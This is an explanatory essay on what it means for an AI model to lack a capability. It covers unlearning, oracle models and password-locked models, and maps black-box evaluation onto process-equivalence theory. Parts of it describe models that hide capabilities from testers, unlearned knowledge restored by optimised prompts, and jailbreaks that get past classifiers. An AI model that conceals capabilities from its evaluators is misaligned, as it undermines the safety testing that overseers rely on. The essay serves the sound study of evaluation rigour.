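# When Passing Behavioural Tests Shows That an AI Model Has Lost a Capability

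## What does it mean to say that a model no longer has a capability?

In AI safety, a capability is something that people can get a model to do by some stated means, such as multiplying two numbers, translating from Korean, or finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it. Some capabilities are dangerous enough that developers would prefer a model without them. They can keep the relevant material out of the training data, or train the finished model further to remove the ability, which is called unlearning. They then test the model, which passes a test if it fails to do the task. If it fails at every task the testers set, the developer may report that the capability is gone. Such reports inform release decisions and safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

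How much the tests support depends on what "gone" means, and people use the word for quite different states of affairs.

### What a language model is and what acts on it

Most of the models in question are language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given a text, it returns a probability for each word that might follow. In their example the text "So long and thanks for" yields 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and smaller numbers for other words. A program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Long answers come about in the same way, with one more factor for each word. (Strictly, the unit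 is the token, which is a word or a piece of one.)

The model is a function p(w | x; θ) that gives the probability of the next token w, given text x and weights θ. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. A model is frozen when training has stopped and its weights no longer change. The same text then gives the same probabilities every time, though the answers drawn from them vary. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and let customers send text and get text back. Outsiders then have black-box access, which means they can choose inputs and see outputs but can't see or change the weights.

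Prompting means changing the text a frozen model receives, which can greatly change its behaviour. A scaffold is ordinary software that prompts the model automatically. It calls the model repeatedly, perhaps first for a plan and then for each step, and feeds earlier results back in. It may also give the model tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and paste their output into the text. Prompts, scaffolds and tools all change x but not θ. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and changes θ, producing a different function.

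### Unable, unwilling or blocked

If a model gives the wrong answer to 23 × 47, it may be unable to multiply, or the prompt may have been poor. To separate these possibilities, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting and possessing a capability in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

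If such a prompt exists and the developer does not know it, the capability is hidden from the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training "password-locked" models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it does not. Anybody who tests without the password sees only the weak performance. Greenblatt and colleagues define having a capability in terms of what prompts can elicit, which, as they point out, leaves out whatever a user with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. That is a large omission when the question is whether a capability has been removed.

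A model's capabilities are distinct from its willingness to use them, which is usually called propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. A model can have propensities without having wishes. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) observes that such training discourages the use of a capability on common inputs while leaving the capability intact. Testers easily confuse capability with propensity. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), many existing tests of propensity also pick up differences in capability or the workings of a refusal mechanism. Tests of capability can also mistake refusal for inability.

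A product can also fail at a task because something outside the model blocks it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products that share one model. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen the traffic) detect requests about cybersecurity and send them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on its tests of offensive cyber skill. Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same model with those safeguards removed, and Anthropic said it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore wrong about the model, although the first sentence under it correctly states that the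 new version "will be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks".

Anthropic had made a different kind of statement about an earlier model, Opus 4.7, one that concerned the model's weights. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". To check this, one would have to test the model with the filters switched off.

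### Unlearning and the model that never learned

Unlearning starts with an original model (some papers call it the reference or base model) that has the unwanted capability. It uses two sets of examples, a forget set whose influence on the model should be removed and a retain set whose influence should be kept. A good method produces a model that does badly on tasks like those in the forget set and about as well as before on other tasks.

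Researchers use the term "unlearning" for different aims. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three types. Exact unlearning seeks a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. Approximate unlearning weakens the influence of the forget set by some statistical measure. Heuristic unlearning, as the paper describes it, trains a model to refuse to produce the forbidden content. This third type is also called unlearning, although training for refusal changes whether the model will produce the content rather than whether it can.

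Exact unlearning is defined by comparison with a model that was never trained on the material. For capabilities, Lee and colleagues call this the oracle model and define it as one trained on the original model's data after perfect removal of everything directly related to the unwanted capability. (Feng and colleagues call it a "retain model".) An oracle is unlikely to exist for a large commercial model, because someone would have to audit the whole training corpus and then pay for a second training run. Researchers get round this by using models small enough to train twice, or by inventing the facts to be unlearned. The TOFU dataset, for example, describes 200 fictitious authors, and Feng and colleagues used it with Phi-1.5, which was released before the dataset and so could not have been trained on it.

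Arithmetic is a simple example to use throughout. Two models have the same design. The oracle model was trained on English, addition and subtraction, but never on multiplication. The original model was trained on all four, and its developer then trained it to give the same probabilities as the oracle model for every text. The result is the unlearned model. Given 23 × 47, the oracle model might put most of its probability on 70, because it has only seen such numbers added. The unlearned model would then do the same, and both would give the correct answer, 1081, the same low probability. Lee and colleagues built a pair much like this, with division as well as multiplication in the forget set.

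### Three claims of absence

A developer who says that the unlearned model has lost multiplication could be making any of these claims:

1. The tests did not show the capability.
2. No input brings it out.
3. Restoring it costs as much as teaching it to the oracle model.

To make claim 1 about the pair, a tester might give both models 500 multiplication problems and find that the unlearned model gets no more of them right than the oracle model does. The claim describes only what happened on those problems, with that wording and one way of marking the answers, so it would still be true if some password made the unlearned model multiply perfectly.

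If claim 2 is true, no password can unlock the capability, because the claim covers every text the model can take in, including whatever a scaffold might assemble. Nobody can try all of these texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 different prompts of 100 tokens. Claim 2 implies claim 1, since every test question is an input, but a password-locked model shows that claim 1 can be true when claim 2 is false.

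Taken literally, claim 2 is too strong even for the oracle model. Given a prompt explaining that 23 × 47 means adding up 47 copies of 23, and a scaffold that has it do the additions one at a time, a model that never saw a multiplication could still work out the product. As with the French dictionary, it is hard to say in general where reminding a model ends and teaching it begins.

Feng and colleagues found the same difficulty in a real evaluation. Earlier researchers had used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% when placed before multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers to that share of the test's roughly 1,300 questions amount to about 1,430 bits of information, and that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. The string could therefore have contained the answers.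 This doesn't prove that it did, especially since the search had used fewer than ten questions, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the knowledge came from the model or from the prompt.

We can resolve this by giving the oracle model the same prompt. If both models can now multiply, they learned it from the prompt. If only the unlearned model can, its weights still held something that helped it multiply. Claim 2 is therefore best read as meaning that no input makes the unlearned model multiply better than the oracle model does.

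To test claim 3, someone fine-tunes both models on multiplication problems and measures what each needs (examples, training steps, computing time) to reach, say, 90% accuracy. The claim holds if the unlearned model needs at least as much as the oracle model. Claim 3 implies claim 2, provided that prompting counts as a way to restore a capability. If some prompt worked only on the unlearned model, restoring multiplication would take one prompt, whereas the oracle model would need a course of training. Claim 2 does not imply claim 3, because it concerns a frozen model and fine-tuning changes the weights. Two models could give identical probabilities for every text and still have weights at very different distances from weights that can multiply. Even claim 3 allows that the unlearned model could relearn multiplication, since the oracle model can learn it too.

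### Gone for which observers, in which contexts

All of these claims have one form. Observers of class O, the claim goes, cannot tell the unlearned model from the oracle model in contexts of class C. A context is everything placed around a model that makes use of it: a prompt, a scaffold, a tool, a training procedure. Write U for the unlearned model, R for the oracle model, and c[U] for the system that results from putting U into context c. An observer o examines the system and reports success or failure. Since models draw their answers at random, the comparison is between probabilities, with some small tolerance ε. For every o in O and every c in C,

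|P(o reports success on c[U]) − P(o reports success on c[R])| ≤ ε.

For safety alone, it would be enough for U to do no better than R. The two-sided version also requires that U not do conspicuously worse than R, because such a gap would reveal that somebody had trained U away from the subject.

| Claim about the pair | Contexts C | Observers O | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests did not show multiplication | The 500 test prompts | A marker who checks final answers | A better score for U on those prompts |
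| No input brings it out | Every prompt and scaffold around the frozen model | Anyone who sees the outputs | One input on which U multiplies and R does not |
| Restoring it costs as much as teaching R | Fine-tuning procedures as well | Anyone who can also count the cost of training | A procedure that gets U to multiply sooner than R |

The claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies O. If the developer's matching was slightly imperfect, U might give 1081 a probability of one in a thousand while R gives it one in a million. A marker who reads twenty answers will almost certainly miss the difference, but an observer who can read the probabilities will find it with a single query. An observer who can compare both weight files can tell any two models apart unless they are exact copies, so if O includes everybody, no unlearned model qualifies. The choice of O also matters in practice. Feng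 and colleagues tried the same kind of optimised string under different ways of scoring. It brought an unlearned model nearly back to its original accuracy when the scorer took the answer letter with the highest probability, but helped little when the scorer used the model's text.

Leaving out C causes a similar problem. "Has no cyber capability" is a fairly accurate description of Fable 5 behind its classifiers, but a very inaccurate one of the same weights without them. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt, script or harness that lets a user work with the model as if the safeguards were not there. A developer that keeps its weights in house has some control over the contexts its model will meet. If it publishes the weights or someone steals them, C expands to include every fine-tuning procedure anyone chooses to run, and a claim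 that was true before may become false even though the weights haven't changed.

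## What are the main notions of behavioural equivalence, and what can each observer see?

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how the comparison of two systems depends on the observer, mainly for programs that run side by side and exchange signals. De Nicola and Hennessy (1984), in *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, explained why such programs need their own theory. A Pascal program computes a function from inputs to outputs, so two Pascal programs that compute the same function are equivalent apart from efficiency. Describing a program that interacts with its surroundings while it runs as such a function is either impossible or leaves out much of what matters about it. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen alternatives to the function as a basis for comparing these programs.

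### Processes as states and transitions

Nearly all the candidates start from the same model, the labelled transition system. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of transitions, each leading from one state to another and labelled with an action. The notation p —a→ q means that the system can move from state p to state q by performing a. *Process behaviour* (Cerone and Hennessy, 2010) gives the example of a vending machine. A coin takes it from the state "wait" to the state "select", where the customer can ask for coffee or tea. The machine makes the drink and returns to "wait" by an internal move, written τ, which nobody outside can observe.

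A process is a state together with everything that can happen from it. In the notation for small processes, ab means "a, then b, then stop", and a plus sign separates alternatives. For a simpler vending machine that serves one drink and then stops, let a stand for the coin, b for coffee and c for tea. The process a(b+c) accepts a coin and then offers both drinks. The process ab+ac also accepts a coin, but it has two transitions labelled a. One leads to a state that offers only coffee and the other to a state that offers only tea, and the customer cannot influence which one the coin triggers. A process with this kind of uncontrolled branching is nondeterministic.

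*The Linear Time* compares notions of behavioural equivalence by imagining a process inside a black box and varying the controls on the outside. Van Glabbeek calls these set-ups "button pushing experiments", an idea that goes back to Robin Milner. Each set of controls allows an observer to make certain observations, and two processes are equivalent for that observer if they allow exactly the same ones. Because the comparison covers everything that could happen in some run, it assumes that the observer can restart the process as often as needed. The set-ups differ in what the observer can do during a run. All of them ignore timing and probability, so an outcome that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as one that occurs every time.

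### Watching the display

In the simplest set-up, the observer presses nothing and only writes down the name of each action as the box displays it. The resulting sequence is called a trace. Formally, a₁a₂…aₙ is a trace of p if transitions labelled a₁, a₂, …, aₙ lead, in that order, from p to some state, and T(p) is the set of all traces of p. Two processes p and q are trace equivalent if T(p) = T(q). Both vending machines have the traces a, ab and ac, plus the empty trace, which results when the observer stops watching before anything happens.

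This observer misses a lot, including whether a process has stopped. The processes ab and ab+a have the same traces, but ab+a sometimes stops after taking the coin. The trace machine's display keeps showing the name of the last action after the process stops, so a machine that has broken down looks the same as one that is still processing the coin.

If the display instead goes blank when no further action is possible, the observer can also record completed traces, which are those that end in a state without transitions. Two processes are completed-trace equivalent if they have the same traces and the same completed traces. The only completed trace of ab is ab, while ab+a also has a, so an observer can tell them apart if the display goes blank after a. The blank display doesn't help distinguish the original pair, a(b+c) and ab+ac, because both have exactly the completed traces ab and ac. An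 observer of either one will see coffee on some days and tea on others.

### Blocking some of the actions

A customer who wants coffee would soon notice the difference. Van Glabbeek's failures machine gives the observer a similar power by adding a switch for every action, which the observer can set to "free" or "blocked" at any time. The process can start only free actions. If it reaches a state in which everything it could do next is blocked, the machine halts for good and the display goes blank. The observer then records a failure pair ⟨σ, X⟩, where σ is the sequence of actions so far and X is the set of actions that were free at the end. A process p has the failure pair ⟨σ, X⟩ if σ leads from p to some state q that has no transition labelled with a member of X. We then say that q refuses X. Two processes are failures equivalent if they have the same failure pairs.

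If the observer leaves coin (a) and coffee (b) free and blocks tea (c), the display for a(b+c) always shows a and then b. The display for ab+ac sometimes shows a and then goes blank, because the coin has led to the state that offers only tea. The pair ⟨a, {b}⟩ is therefore a failure pair of ab+ac but not of a(b+c), which can never refuse coffee after a coin.

Buttons can replace the switches. The process then waits until the observer presses one, and the button goes down if the process can perform that action and stays up if it can't. Pressing a button amounts to setting a switch to "free", provided that the observer can press several at once. For example, ab+ac+a differs from ab+ac in that it may take the coin and offer nothing. An observer who presses one button at a time, and ends the run at the first refusal, can't tell the two machines apart, because each has some runs where the coffee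 button stays up after a coin and some where the tea button does. An observer who presses both buttons together can discover that ab+ac+a sometimes refuses both.

It also matters what happens after a refusal. The failures machine halts permanently, but one could build a box that merely idles until the observer changes the switches. Take

P = a(b+cd) + a(f+ce) and Q = a(b+ce) + a(f+cd).

P and Q have the same failure pairs. On the idling machine, though, the observer can free only b after a, see that nothing happens, and then free the other actions too. The refusal of b shows which branch the process is in, so if c follows, P will continue with e and Q with d. Van Glabbeek calls the corresponding relation failure trace equivalence, and it is strictly finer than failures equivalence.

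### May and must testing

De Nicola and Hennessy defined nearly the same equivalence in a different way, working out the details for CCS, Milner's small language for communicating processes. Their observers are themselves processes, written in the same notation as the processes under test. A test runs alongside the process, and the two advance together by performing matching actions. Either can also make internal moves on its own. A run succeeds if it reaches a state in which the test can perform ω, a special action that signals success.

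Since the process or the test can be nondeterministic, one test can have several possible runs. A process *may* pass a test if at least one run succeeds, and it *must* pass if every run succeeds.

The test "a, then b, then success" distinguishes the two vending machines. With a(b+c), the process and the test first perform a together. The process then offers b and c, but the test takes part only in b, so b happens and the test reports success. This is the only possible run, so a(b+c) both may and must pass. With ab+ac, the run also starts with a, but the process is then in one of two states. If it offers b, the test succeeds. If it offers only c, the process and the test have no action in common and the run is stuck. So ab+ac may pass the test, but it isn't true that it must.

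Two processes are testing equivalent if, for every test, they agree on whether they may pass it and whether they must. Cerone and Hennessy point out that an observer who applies tests has very limited power over the process, because applying a test just means running it to completion. May testing alone distinguishes processes only by their traces, since a process may pass the test "a, then b, then success" if and only if ab is one of its traces. Must testing underlies the theory of failures.

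Testing equivalence is the same relation as failures equivalence for processes that have no internal moves and are finitely branching, meaning that every reachable state has only finitely many transitions. Van Glabbeek credits De Nicola with the proof. The main idea is to build, for any failure pair ⟨σ, X⟩, a test that follows σ action by action. At any point before σ is complete, the test can also make an internal move to success. After σ, it offers all the actions in X, each followed by success. A run of this test can end without success only if the process performs the whole of σ and then refuses X. So a process must pass the test exactly when ⟨σ, X⟩ is not one of its failure pairs, and processes with different failure pairs give different results on some test.

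Conversely, if a run gets stuck without success, the process has performed some sequence σ and now refuses everything the test offers, which is again a failure pair. Infinite runs add no information here, because the finite traces of a finitely branching process determine its infinite ones. Internal moves complicate this, because a process could make them forever. De Nicola and Hennessy count such a run as unsuccessful unless the test has already succeeded.

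### Copying the machine

In a(bc+bd), the b step determines whether c or d follows, whereas in abc+abd the a step does. Neither observing blocking nor running tests reveals this difference. Both processes can perform only a at first and then only b, after which each may be in a state that offers only c or in one that offers only d. They therefore have the same failure pairs and the same results on every test.

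An observer who can copy the machine mid-run can tell a(bc+bd) from abc+abd. The observer lets the machine perform a, copies it in that state, and runs each copy separately. With a(bc+bd), one copy may continue with b and c and another with b and d, whereas with abc+abd all the copies are in the same branch, so they all end in c or all end in d. An undo button works just as well. After a, b and c, the observer presses it twice to return the machine to its state after a, then tries b again. Only a(bc+bd) can then continue with d.

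Bisimulation is the finest of the standard notions, and its usual definition doesn't mention observers at all. It is due to Milner, in a formulation by David Park. A bisimulation is a relation R between processes such that, whenever p R q,

- if p —a→ p′, then there is a q′ with q —a→ q′ and p′ R q′;
- if q —a→ q′, then there is a p′ with p —a→ p′ and p′ R q′.

Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. For example, a machine with one state and an a-transition back to itself is bisimilar to a machine that alternates between two states by a-transitions. The relation that pairs the single state with each of the other two is a bisimulation, because each a-transition in one machine can be matched by an a-transition in the other, and the resulting states are also paired.

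The definition can also be read as a game. An attacker chooses one of the two processes and makes a move in it, and a defender has to answer in the other process with a move of the same name. They continue from the two new states, and the attacker may switch processes in any round. A player who can't move loses, and the defender wins if the game goes on forever. The processes are bisimilar if the defender can win however the attacker plays. For the pair above, the attacker first plays a, moving abc+abd to bc, and the defender has to move a(bc+bd) to bc+bd. The attacker switches to bc+bd and plays b to reach d, and the defender can only move from bc to c. The attacker then plays d, which the defender can't match.

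The freedom to switch sides lets bisimulation distinguish processes that copying alone cannot. Compare a(bc+b) with abc+a(bc+b). In the second process, a may lead to the state bc, where *every* b leaves c available. In the first, a always leads to bc+b, where b may leave no further action possible. An observer who has reached bc could make a thousand copies, try b on each and find every time that c can follow. But a thousand copies of bc+b could all happen to behave the same way, so this observation is possible with both processes and doesn't distinguish them, even though they are not bisimilar.

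### What it takes to see bisimulation

To tell these two apart, the observer has to know that it has seen every alternative. This ability is called global testing. Milner used the weather to illustrate one way to get it. Suppose that the weather determines which transition occurs when several have the same label, that there are only finitely many kinds of weather, and that the experimenter controls it. The experimenter can then try b on a fresh copy in each kind of weather. If c is available every time, the state is bc. Milner noted the drawback that a fixed number of weathers also limits how many alternatives a process can have. But without a fixed number, the experiment has no definite end.

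Kim Larsen and Arne Skou proposed repeating the experiment instead. They assumed that every transition has some probability, so an observer who repeats an experiment enough times can be as confident as they like that they have seen every transition. If no transition from bc+b has a probability below 5%, the chance that 90 copies all miss the b that leads to a dead stop is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. The observer is never certain, and needs to know a lower bound on the probabilities to calculate how confident to be after 90 copies.

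Van Glabbeek reports that Bard Bloom, Sorin Istrail and Albert Meyer, among others, argued that global testing is unrealistic. Few experimenters can duplicate a running system in its exact state, and fewer still can make it go through every alternative. An observer who could do both would see more than bisimulation captures, so bisimulation doesn't quite match the view of the observers who were supposed to justify it. Milner's experimenter could find out which weather goes with which transition, and Larsen and Skou's could estimate how often each transition occurs.

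Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003), in *Bisimulation Can’t Be Traced*, object that bisimulation makes too many distinctions. They describe two simple programs that are not bisimilar, although either could replace the other anywhere in a CCS program without visible effect. Korver (1993), in *A Theory for Simulator Tools*, reached a similar conclusion about software for exploring the behaviour of processes. Such a tool induces bisimulation equivalence if two processes allow the same simulations exactly when they are bisimilar, and Korver proved that no "reasonable" tool does this.

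The argument against bisimulation is weaker when probabilities count as part of the behaviour, so that the observer learns how often things happen and not only what can happen. Larsen and Skou introduced a probabilistic version of bisimilarity. In *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, Deng and Feng give an elementary proof that this version coincides with a simple testing equivalence for reactive probabilistic processes with finitely many states.

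### How the notions line up

Van Glabbeek arranged the equivalences in a diagram he called the linear time–branching time spectrum. For finitely branching processes that perform one action at a time and make no internal moves, he found fifteen distinct equivalences. Trace equivalence is the coarsest of the standard ones and bisimulation the finest. An observation is a single sequence of events at the linear end of the spectrum and a tree at the branching end, where the observer can explore several continuations from the same state.

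A small logical language, due to Matthew Hennessy and Milner, makes the differences precise. The formula ⟨a⟩φ means that the process can perform a and reach a state where φ holds. There is also "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), and ⟨a⟩ alone means just that a is possible. Each equivalence corresponds to a set of permitted formulas:

- A trace observer can use only chains such as ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩.
- A failures observer can end a chain with a list of impossible actions. The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩ holds for ab+ac but not for a(b+c).
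- Copying allows "and" anywhere. The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⟨c⟩ ∧ ⟨b⟩⟨d⟩) holds for a(bc+bd) but not for abc+abd.
- Global testing allows "not" anywhere. The formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩¬⟨c⟩ expresses that some a leads to a state where no b makes c impossible. It holds for abc+a(bc+b) but not for a(bc+b).

The table compares five of the equivalences on the pairs used so far. Ready simulation is the relation for an observer who can copy the machine and can also see which actions the current state offers from a row of lamps.

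| Equivalence | ab and ab+a | a(b+c) and ab+ac | a(bc+bd) and abc+abd | a(bc+b) and abc+a(bc+b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | same | same | same | same |
| Completed trace | different | same | same | same |
| Failures (and testing) | different | different | same | same |
| Ready simulation | different | different | different | same |
| Bisimulation | different | different | different | different |

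These five notions can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but the whole spectrum can't. An observer who can copy the machine but can't detect refusals sees no difference between ab and ab+a, while an observer with the failures machine can tell them apart by a blank display. The first observer can distinguish a(bc+bd) from abc+abd but the second can't, so neither is stronger than the other.

With so many notions, finding out which ones hold for a given pair of processes can take some work. Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann (2021), in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once*, automated this for processes with finitely many states. Their algorithm uses an extended version of the bisimulation game to collect the simplest formulas that separate the two processes. In one of their examples, a(b+c)+ad and a(b+d)+a(c+d) have the same completed traces, but only the first can refuse d after a, so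 the two are not failures equivalent.

### Park's theorem

Park proved that all the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for deterministic processes, which are those where every sequence of actions leads to at most one state. For example, a(b+c) is deterministic, but ab+ac is not. Trace equivalence is the coarsest equivalence in the spectrum, so the main step of the proof is to show that deterministic processes with the same traces are bisimilar.

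Let R relate two deterministic processes whenever they have the same traces. Suppose that p R q and p —a→ p′. Then a is a trace of p and hence of q, so q —a→ q′ for some q′. Because p is deterministic, p′ is the only state it can reach by a, so the traces of p′ are exactly the sequences σ for which aσ is a trace of p. The same holds for q′ and q. Since p and q have the same traces, so do p′ and q′. Both are also deterministic, because every state reachable from a deterministic process is deterministic, so p′ R q′. The same argument works from q to p, so R is a bisimulation. Trace equivalence and bisimilarity therefore coincide on deterministic processes, and every equivalence that lies between them agrees with both.

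Someone who knows that two processes are deterministic can compare them by watching the display, without using switches, copies or weather. They would still need the full set of traces for each process, which may be infinite, and their knowledge that the processes are deterministic has to come from elsewhere. Traces alone can never show that a process is nondeterministic, because every process has the same traces as some deterministic one. Merging all the states that the same sequence leads to produces this deterministic process. For example, ab+ac becomes a(b+c).

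The theorem applies only if both processes are deterministic. For example, ab is deterministic and has the same traces as ab+a, which is not, but the two are not even completed-trace equivalent. By contrast, van Glabbeek shows that two failures equivalent processes are bisimilar if at least one of them is deterministic.

### Which equivalence to use

The founders of the field disagreed about how finely a general theory should distinguish processes. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) quotes Tony Hoare's comparison of Milner's CCS with his own theory, CSP. Milner equated processes only where this seemed absolutely essential, so that others could add further identifications to suit their purposes. Hoare did the opposite, making "as many identifications as possible, preserving only the most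 essential distinctions".

Van Glabbeek thinks process theory should work out which equivalence suits which application, rather than look for one "true" equivalence. Which aspects of behaviour matter depends on the environment in which a system will run and on what its user cares about. He considers it natural to choose the coarsest equivalence that still captures everything the environment can detect. More pairs of processes are then equal, which gives a proof of equality the best chance of succeeding. Under a finer equivalence, two systems might count as different because of something that nobody in that environment could notice.

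People often don't know in advance what a system's environment will be able to do, and they may later move the system into a more demanding environment. A proof based on a coarse equivalence may then no longer apply. For example, a proof by completed traces that a(b+c) and ab+ac are interchangeable fails once the environment can refuse b or c. Van Glabbeek therefore recommends using the finest equivalence that is convenient to work with. He considers bisimulation a safe choice because it is hard to imagine an environment that could distinguish bisimilar processes. He mentions ready simulation as an alternative for those who agree with Bloom and colleagues about what observers can see.

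## Which of these notions does a black-box evaluation of a language model correspond to?

People who test language models seldom use the terms of process theory, but we can derive the correspondence from the definitions. We can treat the model and its sampler (the program that draws the tokens) as a single process whose state is the text so far. Either the tester types the next token or the sampler draws it from the model's probabilities. In both cases, adding the token w takes the process from state x to state xw.

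Each benchmark question produces a trace, which is the sequence of tokens in the run, each marked as added by the tester or the sampler. For example, the tester types "23 × 47 =" and the sampler adds "1081" or "70". A benchmark with 500 questions produces 500 traces, out of a set of possible traces too large to list.

Marking the answers turns each question into a test in De Nicola and Hennessy's sense, which sends the question, receives the answer and performs ω, the success action, if the answer is right. Many evaluations allow several attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is may testing. The statement "the model refuses every attempt" is a must claim about a different test, one that performs ω when the answer is a refusal. One compliant answer disproves this claim, but it can't be proved by any number of refusals. A developer who says that no input makes the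 model multiply is denying a may claim for every test that performs ω when the model multiplies.

### Why the tests need probabilities

Taken literally, may testing can't separate any two ordinary language models. The last layer of a model gives each token i a number zᵢ, called a logit. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula that turns logits into probabilities:

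P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would write any given four-token string about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The untrained model, the oracle model R and the unlearned model U therefore all may pass the multiplication test.

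Must testing fails for the same reason. If some answer would fail a test, every model has some chance of giving it, so no model is guaranteed to pass. All models with the same vocabulary get the same results on every may test and every must test, provided that answers have a length limit.

Samplers often discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, and at temperature zero they always take the most likely token. Some strings then become impossible, so may testing can distinguish models again, but the result depends on the cut-off. In the earlier example, U gives 1081 (here a single token) a probability of one in a thousand, and R gives it one in a million. If the sampler drops every token with a probability below one in ten thousand, U can pass but R can't. If it drops every token below one in a hundred, neither can pass.

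The better remedy is to record how often a test succeeds. Wang and Larsen extended may and must testing this way in 1992, and Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues later worked out the theory for processes without infinite runs (*Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*). Running test T on process P yields a set A(T, P) of success probabilities, one for each way of settling the choices in the process that have no stated odds. The may version compares two processes by the largest probability in each set, and the must version by the smallest.

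A choice with no specified probabilities differs from a random draw. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A model-independent theory of probabilistic testing*, compare a process that can take either of two branches, with no probabilities given, to one that tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The first can reach a given branch with certainty, while the second reaches it with probability at most ½. Suppose that a service sends each question to one of two models by an unknown rule, and that the models solve it with probabilities 0.001 and 0.6. Then A(T, P) = {0.001, 0.6}, and anyone claiming that the service lacks the capability has to account for the model that succeeds with probability 0.6.

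A single frozen model with a fixed sampler involves no choices of this kind, so each set contains one number, and the may and must versions both reduce to comparing success rates. Two models are equivalent if every test succeeds equally often on both. This is the earlier condition on U and R with the tolerance ε set to zero.

Requiring that U do no better than R on every test is equivalent to requiring that they do equally well, because every test has an opposite that succeeds exactly when the original fails. If U did worse than R on one test, it would do better on the opposite test. A developer who wants only the one-sided claim has to restrict it to tests that reward the dangerous capability.

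The evaluator also has to decide what success rate counts as having the capability. With success probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In 1,000 attempts at 23 × 47, U would have a 63% chance of producing 1081 at least once, and R a 0.1% chance. In ten million attempts, R would almost certainly produce it too. Literal may testing thus corresponds to an attacker with unlimited attempts and a way to recognise the right answer. For a real system, the threshold should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make and how easily they can check each one. It should be much lower for an exploit that a program can test automatically than for advice that only an expert can judge.

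### A frozen model has no hidden branches

Park's theorem, that trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide for deterministic processes, applies to a frozen model even though its answers vary. Chance affects which token the sampler draws, but the new state is just the previous text plus that token. The same visible tokens therefore always lead to the same state, unlike the coin in ab+ac, which can lead to two different states.

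Servers cache intermediate results so that they needn't process the whole text again for each token. This cache adds no information beyond the tokens and the weights, because its contents are a deterministic function of them, as Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*. If someone asks a chatbot to think of a number and the model doesn't write one down, no chosen number is stored anywhere in the machine.

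Without probabilities, Park's theorem implies that all models with the same vocabulary are bisimilar, because they can all produce the same strings. This is absurd, so the comparison should include probabilities. Suppose that U and R assign the same probability to every next token after every text. Pair each state x of U with the state x of R. Any token w is equally likely in both, and drawing it takes both to xw, which is another pair. This pairing is therefore a bisimulation that matches both moves and their probabilities. Conversely, a tester who types x and counts how often w comes next is only recording traces, so two models with the same trace frequencies after every prompt must have the same next-token probabilities.

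The coarsest and finest standard notions therefore coincide for frozen models, as does testing equivalence, which lies between them. The extra powers that separate these notions for other processes tell a tester nothing new about a frozen model. A tester can already copy the machine mid-run by sending the same text again, and undo a step by deleting a token. Blocking some tokens raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion, which the tester could have calculated beforehand.

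A tester who worries that a model has kept a capability gains nothing by moving to a finer process equivalence. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate this. Such a model has no hidden state, because the password is ordinary text. Testers could copy and rewind the model on prompts without the password and never expose the capability, but one ordinary sample with the password would expose it. For frozen models, whether passing the tests shows that the capability is absent depends on which inputs the testers tried and which contexts they allowed.

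*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no evaluator who relies on behaviour can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. If a frozen model's imitation were exact for every possible text, no input would bring out the capability, and claim 2 would be true. The danger is that the model may imitate the weaker one only on the texts that testers try, or that fine-tuning, which turns it into a different model, could bring out the capability.

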